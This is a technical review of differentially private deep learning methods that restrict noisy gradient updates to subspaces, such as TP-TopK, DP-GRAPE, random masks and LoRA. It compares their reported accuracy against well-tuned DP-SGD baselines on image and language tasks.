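TP-TopK first trains all parameters with DP-SGD for T₁ steps. It then gives each parameter p the score

a_p = (1/T₁) Σₜ g̃ₜ,ₚ² − s²,

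where g̃ₜ,ₚ is that parameter's entry in the noisy average gradient at step t, and s is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. Squaring a noisy number adds the noise variance to its expected value, and subtracting s² removes this excess. If the true entry Gₚ stays constant, the expected score is exactly Gₚ². The algorithm keeps the k highest-scoring parameters and freezes the rest. In the second phase, it discards the frozen entries of each per-sample gradient before clipping, and adds noise only to the k active entries.

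Scores are random, so a less important parameter can outrank a more important one. If Gₚ² is larger than G_q², Zhang bounds the probability of the wrong order by

(4s⁴ + 4s²(Gₚ² + G_q²)) / (T₁(Gₚ² − G_q²)²).

In the million-parameter example, the average squared entry is 0.04s². A parameter with ten times that energy has at most a 35/T₁ chance of being ranked below one with no gradient, or 35% after 100 warm-up steps. For an average parameter, the bound is 2,600/T₁, which is below 1 only when the warm-up exceeds 2,600 steps. The warm-up can therefore pick out strong parameters much sooner than it can rank average ones. These bounds come from Chebyshev's inequality and are loose, so the actual error rates should be lower.

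If the gradient were constant, averaging the noisy gradients before squaring would be more precise, because averaging would reduce the noise variance to s²/T₁. Zhang's score squares first, which makes it less precise but allows for a parameter's gradient changing sign during the warm-up. The score also includes sampling error, so a parameter whose per-sample gradients are large but mostly cancel can score highly because its batch average fluctuates. Zhang leaves the effects of clipping and batch sampling on the ranking as an open problem.

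### How much the learned choice adds

One version in the experiments goes through the same warm-up but then activates a random set of parameters. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for training from scratch, averaged over three runs.

| ε | DP-SGD | Random parameters | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 69.7% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 68.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% |

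At ε = 1, the random choice accounts for 8.0 of the 9.2 points gained over DP-SGD. Its share of the gain is between 87% and 89% at all three privacy levels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the learned choice is at most 0.3 points better than the random one.

The advantage of learning is also smallest at ε = 8, where the ranking should be most reliable. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.5 points at ε = 8 and 1.2 at ε = 1, possibly because choosing parameters well matters less when there is less noise to avoid. Zhang nevertheless concludes that the advantage narrows under strong privacy, as the misranking bound suggests.

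Zhang also varied the share of active parameters on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, with one run per setting.

| Share active | Random parameters | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.9% | 72.7% |
| 40% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| 60% | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

The advantage of the learned choice shrinks from 0.85 to 0.12 points as the share grows. This is expected, because a large random set already includes most of the important parameters.

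The results in the random column cast doubt on shorter noise as the main reason for the overall gain. With 80% of the parameters active, the noise vector is only 11% shorter than in DP-SGD, yet accuracy is four points higher. Reducing the share to 20% halves the length of the noise, which should have produced most of the gain if this explanation were right, but accuracy falls slightly. Something else in the two-phase procedure may be responsible, such as its clipping norms, its learning rates or the restart after the warm-up. A two-phase run with every parameter active would test this, but the ablation stops at 80%.

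In *AdaDPIGU*, an earlier method by the same researchers, Zhang and Xie (2025) also estimated each parameter's importance privately, kept 60% of the coordinates and adapted the clipping to each one. They report 73.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, compared with 71.1% for their non-private baseline, and attribute the gain to sparse updates. It is more likely that the non-private baseline was not well tuned or regularized, which is another reason to examine the baselines.

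### Dividing the budget

A longer or less noisy warm-up gives a better ranking but leaves fewer steps and more noise for the second phase. Zhang tested nine combinations on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 with 40% of the parameters active, giving the warm-up 20%, 30% or 40% of the epochs and 20%, 30% or 40% of the privacy budget. Accuracy was highest (71.1%) with 30% of each and lowest (69.1%) with 20% of each. Choosing the active parameters at random gave 69.7% at the same ε, so a poor split can cancel the benefit of learning which ones to use.

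With joint accounting, the warm-up takes less from the second phase than its share of ε suggests, because the squares of the μ values add up. If each phase is treated as one Gaussian release, a total ε of 3 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ ≈ 0.72, and a warm-up with ε = 0.9 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.24. The second phase keeps μ = √(0.72² − 0.24²) ≈ 0.68, so it needs only about 6% more noise than it would with the whole budget. The warm-up trains the model as well as producing the ranking. In DP-SFT's noisy test, the search took three quarters of ε, and adding the ε values of the two stages left the second with a μ of only 0.27. Joint accounting would have left it with about 0.58 and roughly halved its noise.

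### A test on retinal images

Zhang also tested TP-TopK on detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs from the EyePACS dataset, a task closer to the intended use than CIFAR-10. All models were trained from scratch, the private ones with ε = 8. Sensitivity here is the share of diseased eyes that the model detects, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it identifies as healthy.

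| Method | Area under ROC curve | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 71.3% | 61% | 66% |
| DP-SGD | 61.4% | 4% | 99% |
| Random parameters | 66.8% | 46% | 76% |
| Learned parameters | 68.2% | 52% | 74% |

With a fixed threshold for reporting disease, as all the models used, DP-SGD classified almost every eye as healthy, which would make it useless for screening. A lower threshold would have raised its sensitivity and lowered its specificity, without any retraining. The area under the ROC curve covers all thresholds, so it is the fairer comparison. By that measure, TP-TopK scored 6.8 points higher than DP-SGD, and the random choice scored 5.4 points higher than DP-SGD.

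## Random subspaces

A random subspace is drawn without using public data, privacy budget or any information about the gradient, so it is the natural control for a subspace learned from public data or from the private run. If the learned subspace does no better than a random one of the same dimension, learning it did not help. In theory, a random subspace can at best match full DP-SGD, but in some experiments it beats DP-SGD by several points, a result that needs explaining.

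### What a random subspace keeps

If we randomly rotate the d axes of parameter space and divide them into d/k groups of k axes each, the groups together hold all of the gradient's energy. By symmetry, each group holds k/d of it on average, and the same is true of the noise. The fraction of the gradient's energy that a group captures, α, varies little. With a million parameters and k = 1,000, α has a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of about 0.0045%.

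By the earlier one-step calculation, even when the algorithm projects before clipping, the progress of a random subspace relative to DP-SGD is

ρ(1 + R)/(1 + ρR),

which is below 1 and comes close to it only when noise still dominates inside the subspace.

Unequal curvature does not lift this limit, because a random subspace contains sharp and flat directions in their usual proportions. Extending the calculation, which none of these papers does, gives a ratio of about

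(c + R·c̄) / (c + R·c̄ + (1/ρ − 1)·c̄),

where c is the curvature along the gradient and c̄ the average over all directions. This too is below 1, but the loss can be smaller. In the earlier example with 1,000 sharp directions and very flat surroundings, a gradient that lies in the sharp directions has c = 10 and c̄ = 0.011. A random subspace then makes 48% of DP-SGD's progress instead of 2.5%, since most of the projected update points in flatter directions and tolerates longer steps.

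### Preserving distances and recovering a gradient

Jiang and colleagues justify random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For any m points and any ζ between 0 and 1, the lemma guarantees a linear map into slightly more than 8 ln m/ζ² dimensions that multiplies the squared distance between any two of the points by a factor between 1 − ζ and 1 + ζ. For 1,000 gradients and ζ = 0.2, about 1,400 dimensions are enough, however many parameters the model has. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the projection preserves the "important" directions of the gradient while the noise affects only the compressed dimensions.

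The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers lengths only within the small space, but training has to return to the large one. Let A be a d-by-k matrix of independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance 1/k. By the lemma, the compressed gradient Aᵀg is about as long as g. Multiplying by A to return to the large space gives AAᵀg, whose expected value is g but whose expected squared length is (1 + (d + 1)/k)·‖g‖². With a million parameters and k = 1,000, the recovered vector is about 32 times as long as the gradient and lies at an angle of about 88 degrees to it.

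Multiplying by A to return to d dimensions also amplifies the noise. If each of the k compressed coordinates receives noise with standard deviation s, the resulting noise vector has expected squared length d·s², the same as in full DP-SGD. The scaling that makes the update correct on average therefore restores all the noise that the projection removed, and the projection adds its own error. Jiang and colleagues' convergence bounds contain such an error, which grows with d² and disappears only as the learning rate goes to zero.

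A vector can be recovered from a few random measurements only if it has some extra structure. *Compression Boosts Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2020) applies compressive sensing to federated learning, in which several parties train a common model and share only their updates. This works because the updates are sparse, meaning that most entries are close to zero. *Differentially private cross-silo federated learning* (2020) projects clipped gradients with a random matrix and uses the same matrix to map them back to the original space, but treats the result only as an approximation of the true sum. It also bounds the sensitivity of the projected gradients separately, which is the step missing from the privacy proof for D2P2-SGD.

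### DP-GRAPE

Mulrooney and colleagues use random projection mainly to save memory. Their method, DP-GRAPE, works on one layer at a time. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at most n, a step runs as follows.

1. During backpropagation, compute each example's gradient for the layer, an m-by-n matrix.
2. Generate an m-by-r matrix P of normal entries with variance 1/r from a stored random seed.
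3. Multiply each gradient by Pᵀ, which leaves an r-by-n matrix, and discard the original before moving to the next layer.
4. Clip each example's projected gradients, taken over all layers together, to length C. Average them and add noise.
5. Update Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square in the projected coordinates.
6. Multiply Adam's step by P and change the weights.

The algorithm draws new matrices at fixed intervals, every 100 steps in the fine-tuning experiments.

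For plain gradient steps and losses with bounded gradients, Mulrooney and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient at the end is of order

√(d·ln(1/δ)) / (Nε),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as for DP-SGD. The projection rank r affects only the logarithmic factors and the number of steps, which is proportional to 1/r. The result fits the calculation above, in which returning to the full space restores the noise energy to d·s². An equal upper bound does not guarantee equal accuracy, however.

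Mulrooney and colleagues trained 85-million-parameter vision transformers from scratch, using r = 64. The table gives the test accuracy of DP-Adam, which is DP-SGD with Adam's update rule, averaged over ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the change in percentage points with two projection methods.

| Dataset | DP-Adam | DP-GRAPE | Naive DP-GaLore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.0% | +1.3 | −12.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.9% | −2.5 | −7.5 |
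| CIFAR-100 | 15.9% | −0.6 | −4.1 |

When noise is overwhelming, theory predicts a near tie like the one between DP-Adam and DP-GRAPE. At ε = 2, standard accounting suggests σ of about 2, so R is at least 340 with batches of 1,000. A rank of 64 keeps about a twelfth of the dimensions in a layer with 768 rows. By the one-step formula, a random subspace then makes at least 97% of DP-SGD's progress, although the formula assumes plain gradient steps instead of Adam. The accuracies are also very low. Without privacy, a vision transformer reaches about 99% on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10, and DP-SGD on a much smaller network exceeds 96% on MNIST at ε = 1.

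Mulrooney and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on six language tasks with 512 training examples per class. DP-GRAPE scored one point higher than DP-Adam on average over ε = 2 and ε = 6, with individual differences ranging from a three-point loss to a five-point gain. The DP-Adam scores came from an earlier paper, so the two methods were not tuned in the same way.

On OPT language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, DP-GRAPE outperformed DP-Adam in 9 of 16 comparisons. Most differences were below one point, but the three largest, of 2.2 to 4.6 points, all favoured DP-GRAPE on the smaller model at ε = 2. In that setting, DP-Adam used a tenth of DP-GRAPE's learning rate and 1.5 times as many steps, so the projection was not the only difference between the methods.

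DP-GRAPE's memory savings are much clearer than any difference in accuracy. DP-Adam stores a full gradient for each example in the batch and two running averages for each parameter, while DP-GRAPE stores all of these in projected form. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large with a batch of 40 took 24.4 gigabytes with DP-GRAPE and 78.1 with DP-Adam. DP-GRAPE could also fine-tune the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model on an 80-gigabyte processor, which DP-Adam could not do even with one example at a time.

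The loss of accuracy at higher ranks described earlier for RoBERTa-Large could come from the projection or from the tuning, because Mulrooney and colleagues chose a new clipping norm for each rank but don't describe a new search for the learning rate. DP-GRAPE also leaves the embedding layer unprojected, which holds roughly 15% of RoBERTa-Large's parameters, so changing the rank r affects the total noise less than it would if every layer were projected.

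### Noise before a singular value decomposition

GaLore, the non-private method that inspired DP-GRAPE, projects each layer's gradient onto its leading singular vectors. To test whether this could work privately, Mulrooney and colleagues plotted the 64 largest singular values of each layer's gradient at the first training step. Without privacy, a few values were much larger than the rest. After clipping with C = 1 and adding noise with σ = 0.5 or 2, the values were nearly equal. A singular value decomposition of such a gradient finds directions that are close to random, and it takes more computation than drawing random directions.

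This finding applies to a single noisy gradient. Noise averages out over many steps while a persistent signal accumulates, which is why Reparametrized Gradient Perturbation could still find useful directions in the total update.

Naive DP-GaLore clips the full gradient, adds noise, and projects the result onto its leading singular vectors. Because its accuracy was poor, Mulrooney and colleagues concluded that projecting before adding noise is critical. But naive DP-GaLore differs from DP-GRAPE in both the order of operations and the kind of projection, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In theory, the order is the more likely explanation. If the singular vectors are nearly random, projecting after adding noise keeps only a share ρ of DP-SGD's progress per step, about a twelfth here, while projecting first keeps almost all of it. Applying a random matrix after adding noise would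 test this, but they do not report such a run.

### Shrinking noise in D2P2-SGD

D2P2-SGD combines random projection with noise whose variance falls as 1/t, where t is the step number. It also divides each per-sample gradient by its length plus a small constant, instead of clipping only the long ones.

Using less noise late in training weakens the privacy guarantee unless the noise starts higher. Ignoring batch sampling, the variance in a run of 1,000 steps must be about 500 times as high as with constant noise at the first step, half as high at the last, and 3.7 times as high on average to give the same guarantee. The schedule may still help, because precise updates matter most near the end.

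Jiang and colleagues' main plots compare the methods at different privacy levels. D2P2-SGD was more accurate than DP-SGD on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, but its ε was higher, at 2.45 compared with 1.06 on SVHN and 2.75 compared with 0.95 on Fashion-MNIST. With constant noise, random projection lowered accuracy.

They also compare test accuracy at the same stated ε on Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
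|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 69.1% | 52.9% | 53.3% | 58.5% |
| Shrinking noise only | 65.5% | 70.6% | 52.4% | 55.7% |
| Random projection only | 60.4% | 67.4% | 58.8% | 63.0% |
| D2P2-SGD | 71.3% | 73.2% | 74.2% | 75.7% |

DP-SGD's accuracy drops here by 16 points between ε = 1 and ε = 2, although it should rise as the privacy requirement loosens. In Zhang's experiments on the same dataset, DP-SGD reached 84.1% at ε = 1 and 89.8% at ε = 8. The baseline was therefore poorly tuned, and even D2P2-SGD is much less accurate than well-tuned DP-SGD. D2P2-SGD also did worse than DP-SGD when the noise parameter was above 6, although projection should help most when the noise is strong.

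### Random sparsification

Random masks restrict training to a subspace spanned by individual parameters. Zhu and Blaschko draw a new mask every epoch and raise the masked share steadily from zero to 50%, 70% or 90%. Masking a large, constant share throughout training made it slow and inaccurate.

They tested the method on two convolutional networks, one of which (H-CNN) works on fixed, hand-designed image features instead of raw pixels. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs.

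| Network | Parameters | ε | DP-SGD | With random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-CNN | 550,000 | 1 | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| DP-CNN | 550,000 | 3 | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| H-CNN | 187,000 | 1 | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| H-CNN | 187,000 | 3 | 69.7% | 70.0% |

Masking raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.1 points across CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. The gains were larger under stronger privacy and usually larger for DP-CNN. Zhu and Blaschko searched over clipping norms and training lengths for both methods, so these baselines are better tuned than most. However, the masked runs had an advantage because the search also covered three possible final shares for each setting. In transfer learning, where few parameters are trained and batches are large, high masking rates did not significantly improve accuracy.

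They also tried choosing which entries to mask by ranking the average noisy gradients from the previous epoch. This was no more accurate than a random mask, and the number of times each parameter was masked followed almost the same distribution as under random selection. One epoch of noisy gradients evidently contained too little signal to rank the entries usefully.

### Why random subspaces sometimes beat DP-SGD

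Results from random subspaces vary widely. In Reparametrized Gradient Perturbation, random directions did worse than DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 but much better on BERT. In Projected DP-SGD, a random matrix rarely improved on DP-SGD. The most puzzling result is that TP-TopK's random control beat DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 by about four to nine points.

One explanation is that masks shorten steps that were too long. Suppose most gradients are longer than C even after masking. Clipping then shortens each of these masked gradients to length C, and its component along the original gradient has length √ρ·C. The mask also shrinks the noise vector to √ρ of its length. At a fixed learning rate, masking therefore changes both the progress and the noise as multiplying the learning rate by √ρ would. Gradually raising the masked share from zero to 90% acts like gradually reducing the learning rate to 32% of its initial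 value.

Zhu and Blaschko's algorithm has a constant learning rate, so their baseline had no such reduction. Their search included the clipping norm, which also scales the steps, but the smallest value they tried was the one earlier work had recommended. Dense DP-SGD with a falling learning rate might have gained as much as the masks did, but they do not report such a run.

Shorter steps cannot account for most of the gain in Zhang's experiments. The gain persisted with 80% of the parameters active, and a mask of that size is equivalent to lowering the learning rate by only 11%.

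Clipping after masking partly explains the shorter steps, because without it the signal would shrink faster than the noise. Zhu and Blaschko's tests support this indirectly, since masks helped only when training used both clipping and noise. None of these papers compares applying the same random mask before clipping with applying it after, though the order usually made little difference for Sha and colleagues' public subspace.

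Zhang compared a fixed random set with one redrawn every epoch on CIFAR-10. The fixed set was 0.3 to 1.1 points better, and both were well ahead of DP-SGD, so the gain over DP-SGD does not come from refreshing the subspace. Zhu and Blaschko likewise found that changing the mask too often could be harmful.

The best-supported explanation is that Zhang's dense baseline was weak. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and ε = 3, Zhu and Blaschko's tuned H-CNN without masks was seven to nine points more accurate than Zhang's DP-SGD and within a point of Zhang's random control. Zhang probably used the same kind of network, because a comparison table in the paper lists the random control's exact scores under "H-CNN + RS" (random sparsification). If so, better tuning of DP-SGD would remove most of the eight-point gain at ε = 1 and all of it at ε = 3. Zhang does not report the learning rates or how the baseline was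 tuned.

A similar problem appears when Mulrooney and colleagues fine-tune a pre-trained vision transformer on CIFAR-100. At ε = 1, DP-GRAPE reached 81.4% accuracy, naive DP-GaLore 65.6% and DP-Adam 49.7%. Naive DP-GaLore also beat DP-Adam at every other privacy level, even though it adds noise in all dimensions and then discards most of the gradient. The search selected the highest available learning rate for all three methods, so DP-Adam might have done considerably better with a higher one.

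## Whether the gain holds across tasks, model sizes and stronger baselines

Several of the largest gains reported for projection came from comparisons with poorly tuned DP-SGD. In language-model fine-tuning, the average gain almost disappears when the baseline is well tuned. For image models trained from scratch, the best accuracy at ε = 8 comes from DP-SGD without projection, but the two approaches have mostly used different networks and training recipes.

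### Images trained from scratch

In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) trained Wide-ResNets, which are convolutional networks with wide layers, and added noise to every parameter. Their best network, with 40 layers and about nine million parameters, reached 81.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The previous record was 71.7% at ε = 7.5. Because the length of the noise vector grows with √d, many researchers had concluded that DP-SGD needed small networks or low-dimensional updates.

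They also started from a network without normalization layers and added one technique at a time, all at ε = 8.

| Technique added | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| Group normalization | 66.3% |
| Batches of 4,096 instead of 256 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardization | 71.2% |
| 16 augmented copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Parameter averaging | 79.7% |

Group normalization rescales activations separately for each image. The more common batch normalization mixes information from different images, so clipping one image's gradient would no longer limit that image's influence. Weight standardization rescales the weights of each convolution. Parameter averaging is a post-processing step that replaces the final parameters with a running average of the parameters during training.

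The augmented copies are shifted or mirrored versions of the same image. The algorithm averages their gradients before clipping, so each image still contributes one vector of length at most C, and the copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee. Averaging also removes components that differ between the copies, which would otherwise count toward the length being clipped. Projecting before clipping has a similar benefit.

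Together, these techniques added almost 29 points without reducing the number of noisy directions. Gradient Embedding Perturbation (GEP) gained 18.5 points on the same dataset at the same ε, but from a baseline of only 56.4%.

The next table compares CIFAR-10 accuracies for networks that had no pre-training on real images. Only the first three methods use a subspace. The hand-crafted features are fixed filters that Tramèr and Boneh combined with a small trained network. The last method, by Tang and colleagues, pre-trains on randomly computer-generated patterns. The figures without projection come from De and colleagues and from Bao and Bindschaedler.

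| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reparametrized Gradient Perturbation | – | 44.0% | – | 63.4% |
| GEP | – | 59.7% | – | 74.9% |
| TP-TopK | 64.4% | – | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| Hand-crafted features | 60.3% | 67.2% | 69.3% | 72.4% |
| Wide-ResNet | 56.8% | 65.9% | 70.7% | 81.4% |
| Pre-training on random patterns | 72.3% | – | – | – |

At ε = 8, the Wide-ResNet is 6.5 points more accurate than the best subspace method. At ε = 1, TP-TopK is 7.6 points ahead of the Wide-ResNet, but a network trained on hand-crafted features is a better comparison because TP-TopK probably uses one too. TP-TopK's gain shrinks from 9.2 to 2.0 points at ε = 1, and from 10.3 to 1.4 points at ε = 3, when the baseline is Zhu and Blaschko's tuned version of such a network. Pre-training on random patterns is eight points more accurate than TP-TopK at ε = 1 and needs neither a subspace nor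 public photographs.

The highest accuracy in Bao and Bindschaedler's 2025 list, 82.5% at ε = 8, came from Klause and colleagues, who added an extra normalization layer to De and colleagues' techniques. When Bao and Bindschaedler combined the two, the extra layer made no reliable difference.

These results do not show that projection would fail to improve the Wide-ResNet. Larger batches reduce the noise only up to a point. When σ is well above 1, the central-limit approximation for Poisson sampling reduces to μ ≈ (B/N)·√T/σ. The noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient is then

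s = σC/B ≈ √T · C/(μN),

which no longer depends on the batch size. For 50,000 images, 1,000 steps, nine million parameters and ε = 8 (μ ≈ 1.67), the noise vector is at least 1.1 times as long as C. If the average clipped gradient is a fifth as long as C, R is about 32, slightly higher than in the million-parameter example. A good subspace could therefore still remove a lot of noise. The missing experiment is De and colleagues' recipe with and without a subspace.

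Their recipe also took eleven times as much computing time per pass over the data as plain DP-SGD on the same network, according to Bao and Bindschaedler's measurements. Projection might still be worthwhile for someone without that much computing time, but the comparisons above don't test this because they don't hold computing time equal.

De and colleagues' 40-layer network has about three times as many parameters as their 16-layer one, so at equal s its noise vector is about 1.8 times as long. The larger network was slightly less accurate at ε = 1 (56.4% compared with 56.8%) and more accurate at every larger ε. The extra dimensions therefore did visible harm only under strong privacy, and very little even there. De and colleagues also saw no benefit from lowering the learning rate during training. This makes it less likely that Zhu and Blaschko's random masks helped by imitating a falling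 learning rate, although the masks may still have compensated for a rate that was too high from the start.

### The cost of noise after pre-training

The rise in accuracy with ε gives a rough estimate of how much any noise-reducing method could gain, because a larger ε allows less noise or more training steps. By this measure, De and colleagues' results differ greatly between training from scratch and fine-tuning.

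| Private data | Public pre-training data | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 56.8% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 70.3% | 81.8% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 86.7% |

JFT-4B is an internal Google collection of four billion labelled images. Fine-tuning the same pre-trained network on ImageNet without privacy gave 88.5%, so removing all the effects of clipping and noise at ε = 1 would add about four points. For CIFAR-10 trained from scratch, raising ε from 1 to 8 alone adds almost 25 points. Projection could improve accuracy far more when there is no suitable public data for pre-training, but most public subspaces can't be computed without such data.

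CIFAR-100 is an exception, since noise still lowers accuracy substantially after pre-training. Mulrooney and colleagues also reported their largest gain from random projection on this dataset, where accuracy rose from 49.7% to 81.4% at ε = 1. However, Bu and colleagues reached 83.0% at the same ε in 2022, as cited by De and colleagues, by privately fine-tuning a large vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. That model may have been larger than the one Mulrooney and colleagues used, but its accuracy shows that a vision transformer can score well above 50% with noise added in all dimensions.

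### Medical images

Techniques that work well on CIFAR-10 do not necessarily work well on other images. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) tested De and colleagues' techniques on the EyePACS retinal photographs and on CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays. They used networks on top of fixed filters or pre-trained features, with ε = 3.

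Normalization helped in most cases, sometimes by a wide margin. For the fixed-filter network, it raised the area under the ROC curve on EyePACS from 57.1% to 66.4%, and for the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, accuracy from 55.2% to 68.3%. The CIFAR-10 gain is larger than TP-TopK's at the same ε. Larger batches and augmented copies helped on most of the X-ray tests but usually not on the EyePACS retinal images. Mokhtari and colleagues suggest that EyePACS is too small for large batches when the number of passes over the data is fixed, because the model then receives too few updates.

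Their results also put TP-TopK's retinal experiment in context. At ε = 8, Zhang reported an area under the ROC curve of 61.4% for DP-SGD and 68.2% for TP-TopK. Mokhtari and colleagues reached 67.4% with the fixed-filter network, without a subspace or public data. A Wide-ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet reached 80.8%. (Zhang's models separated diseased from healthy eyes, while these graded the disease on a five-point scale, so the scores are only loosely comparable.)

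The pre-trained network scored 69.3% at ε = 1, more than eleven points lower than at ε = 8. Noise therefore still seems to be a serious problem for retinal images after pre-training, which makes them a more promising test of projection than CIFAR-10 with pre-training.

### The language-model gains of 2021

The largest gain for a language model came from Reparametrized Gradient Perturbation (RGP). Yu and colleagues reported that BERT averaged 83.9% accuracy with RGP at ε = 8, compared with 65.7% with DP-SGD. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found a bug in the code behind this comparison. It was related to mixed-precision training, which stores some numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory. Once they fixed it, the code fine-tuned the full model on SST-2 about as well as their own code did.

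They then compared RGP with full fine-tuning on two sizes of RoBERTa, also at ε = 8. The table gives average accuracy on the four tasks that Yu and colleagues used, with MNLI counted twice because it has two test sets.

| Method | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| RGP | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, standard objective | 84.7% | 88.1% |
| Full fine-tuning, text infilling | 86.6% | 89.3% |

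With the standard objective, RGP and full fine-tuning had almost equal averages. On the smaller model, RGP scored 5.7 points higher on SST-2 and 2.4 points higher on QNLI, while full fine-tuning scored higher on MNLI and QQP, the duplicate-question task.

Text infilling makes the task resemble pre-training. For a film review, the model fills in the missing word after "It is", and the classifier compares the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". With this change, full fine-tuning beat RGP on every task. But RGP did not use text infilling, so comparing it with full fine-tuning on the standard objective better measures what the subspace adds.

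Most of the 18-point gain came from the original baseline's low score. RGP's average was only one point higher on RoBERTa-base than on BERT, while the average for full fine-tuning was 19 points higher, so the choice of model alone cannot explain why the gain disappeared.

Li and colleagues attribute the strength of full fine-tuning partly to unusual settings. When they fixed the number of passes over the data, the best results came from large batches with a high learning rate, the opposite of what works best without privacy. They also chose a clipping norm so small that it shortened almost every gradient. They tuned these settings on one text-generation task and reused them for the others, so the results do not depend on extensive tuning for each task.

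Their measurements support using the noise-to-signal ratio as a guide. In text generation, the length of the average clipped gradient relative to the noise over the first 30 updates predicted the final score well. Projection can improve this ratio, but so can larger batches, which keep the whole gradient.

There is little sign that noise still limits these models at the usual privacy levels. With text infilling, RoBERTa-base averaged 86.1% accuracy at ε = 3 and 86.6% at ε = 8. But at ε = 8 it was three to five points less accurate on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI than the model Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned without privacy. Clipping may account for part of this gap, as Bu and colleagues' experiments suggested it does in fine-tuning generally.

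### A weak baseline in 2026

The comparison behind DP-SFT has a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues used a batch size of 32, a clipping norm of 10 and the same learning rate for all their private baselines. With these settings, DP-SGD scored 33.5% on MNLI at ε = 4, which is chance level for three possible answers. Li and colleagues reached more than 82% with the same model at ε = 3, even with the standard objective.

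| RoBERTa-base | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, batches of 32, ε = 4 | 75.9% | 60.0% | 33.5% |
| DP-SFT, noisy first stage, ε = 4 | 78.9% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| Li and colleagues, standard objective, ε = 3 | 86.1% | 84.6% | 82.5% |
| Li and colleagues, text infilling, ε = 3 | 91.9% | 87.4% | 82.5% |

When DP-SFT found its subspace privately, it was 7 to 47 points less accurate than full fine-tuning with the standard objective, even though full fine-tuning had the stronger privacy guarantee. DP-SFT would probably benefit from larger batches too, but its gain over a nearly untrained baseline is weak evidence that the subspace would help a well-trained model.

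### Private LoRA

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the number of trained parameters instead of projecting gradients. It freezes each pre-trained weight matrix W and learns a correction LR, where L is a tall matrix with r columns and R is a wide matrix with r rows. With r = 4, a 768-by-768 matrix has 6,144 trained parameters instead of about 590,000. DP-SGD clips and adds noise to the gradients of L and R as usual, so the privacy proof does not change.

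LoRA is closely related to projection. It trains a low-rank update LR to the weights W, usually starting with L = 0 and a random R. If G is the gradient for W, the initial gradient for L is GRᵀ and the initial gradient for R is zero. Without noise, a plain first gradient step with learning rate η therefore changes the weights by −η·GRᵀR, which restricts the update to random directions. L and R both change in later steps, so LoRA can adapt its directions without a separate private search.

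Li and colleagues compared LoRA with other methods by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, to write restaurant descriptions from tables of facts. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures its overlap with descriptions written by people. The results at ε = 8 were as follows.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 63.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 63.2 |
| RGP | 58.5 |
| Prefix-tuning | 49.3 |
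| Top two transformer blocks only | 26.9 |
| Training from scratch | 24.2 |

LoRA trained about 150,000 parameters. At equal s, its noise vector would be about 29 times shorter than full fine-tuning's, yet the two scored almost the same. Prefix-tuning, which trains extra inputs to each layer, had about ten million parameters. It scored 14 points lower than full fine-tuning with privacy, but came within a point of it without privacy. The number of noisy dimensions is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy across different ways of fine-tuning.

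Larger models also did better under the same privacy guarantee. Li and colleagues tuned the settings on the smallest model of each family and reused them for the larger ones, which should have favoured the small models. In dialogue generation at ε = 8, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 23.6 for GPT-2 and 19.3 for a larger version. Private training raised perplexity by 5.1 in the smaller model and 3.9 in the larger one. The curvature argument could explain this, since extra parameters do little harm if noise in their directions hardly changes the loss.

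In later comparisons, whether LoRA does better depends on the baseline. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments with small batches, LoRA was 10 to 21 points better than DP-SGD on all parameters at ε = 4, and 2 to 20 points better at ε = 1. But Mulrooney and colleagues found that private LoRA did worse than DP-Adam in fine-tuning. On RoBERTa-Large, DP-GRAPE beat private LoRA in 11 of 12 combinations of task and privacy level, often by a wide margin. DP-GRAPE was only about one point better than DP-Adam on average, so this comparison gives no strong reason to prefer a low-dimensional method to full fine-tuning for accuracy.

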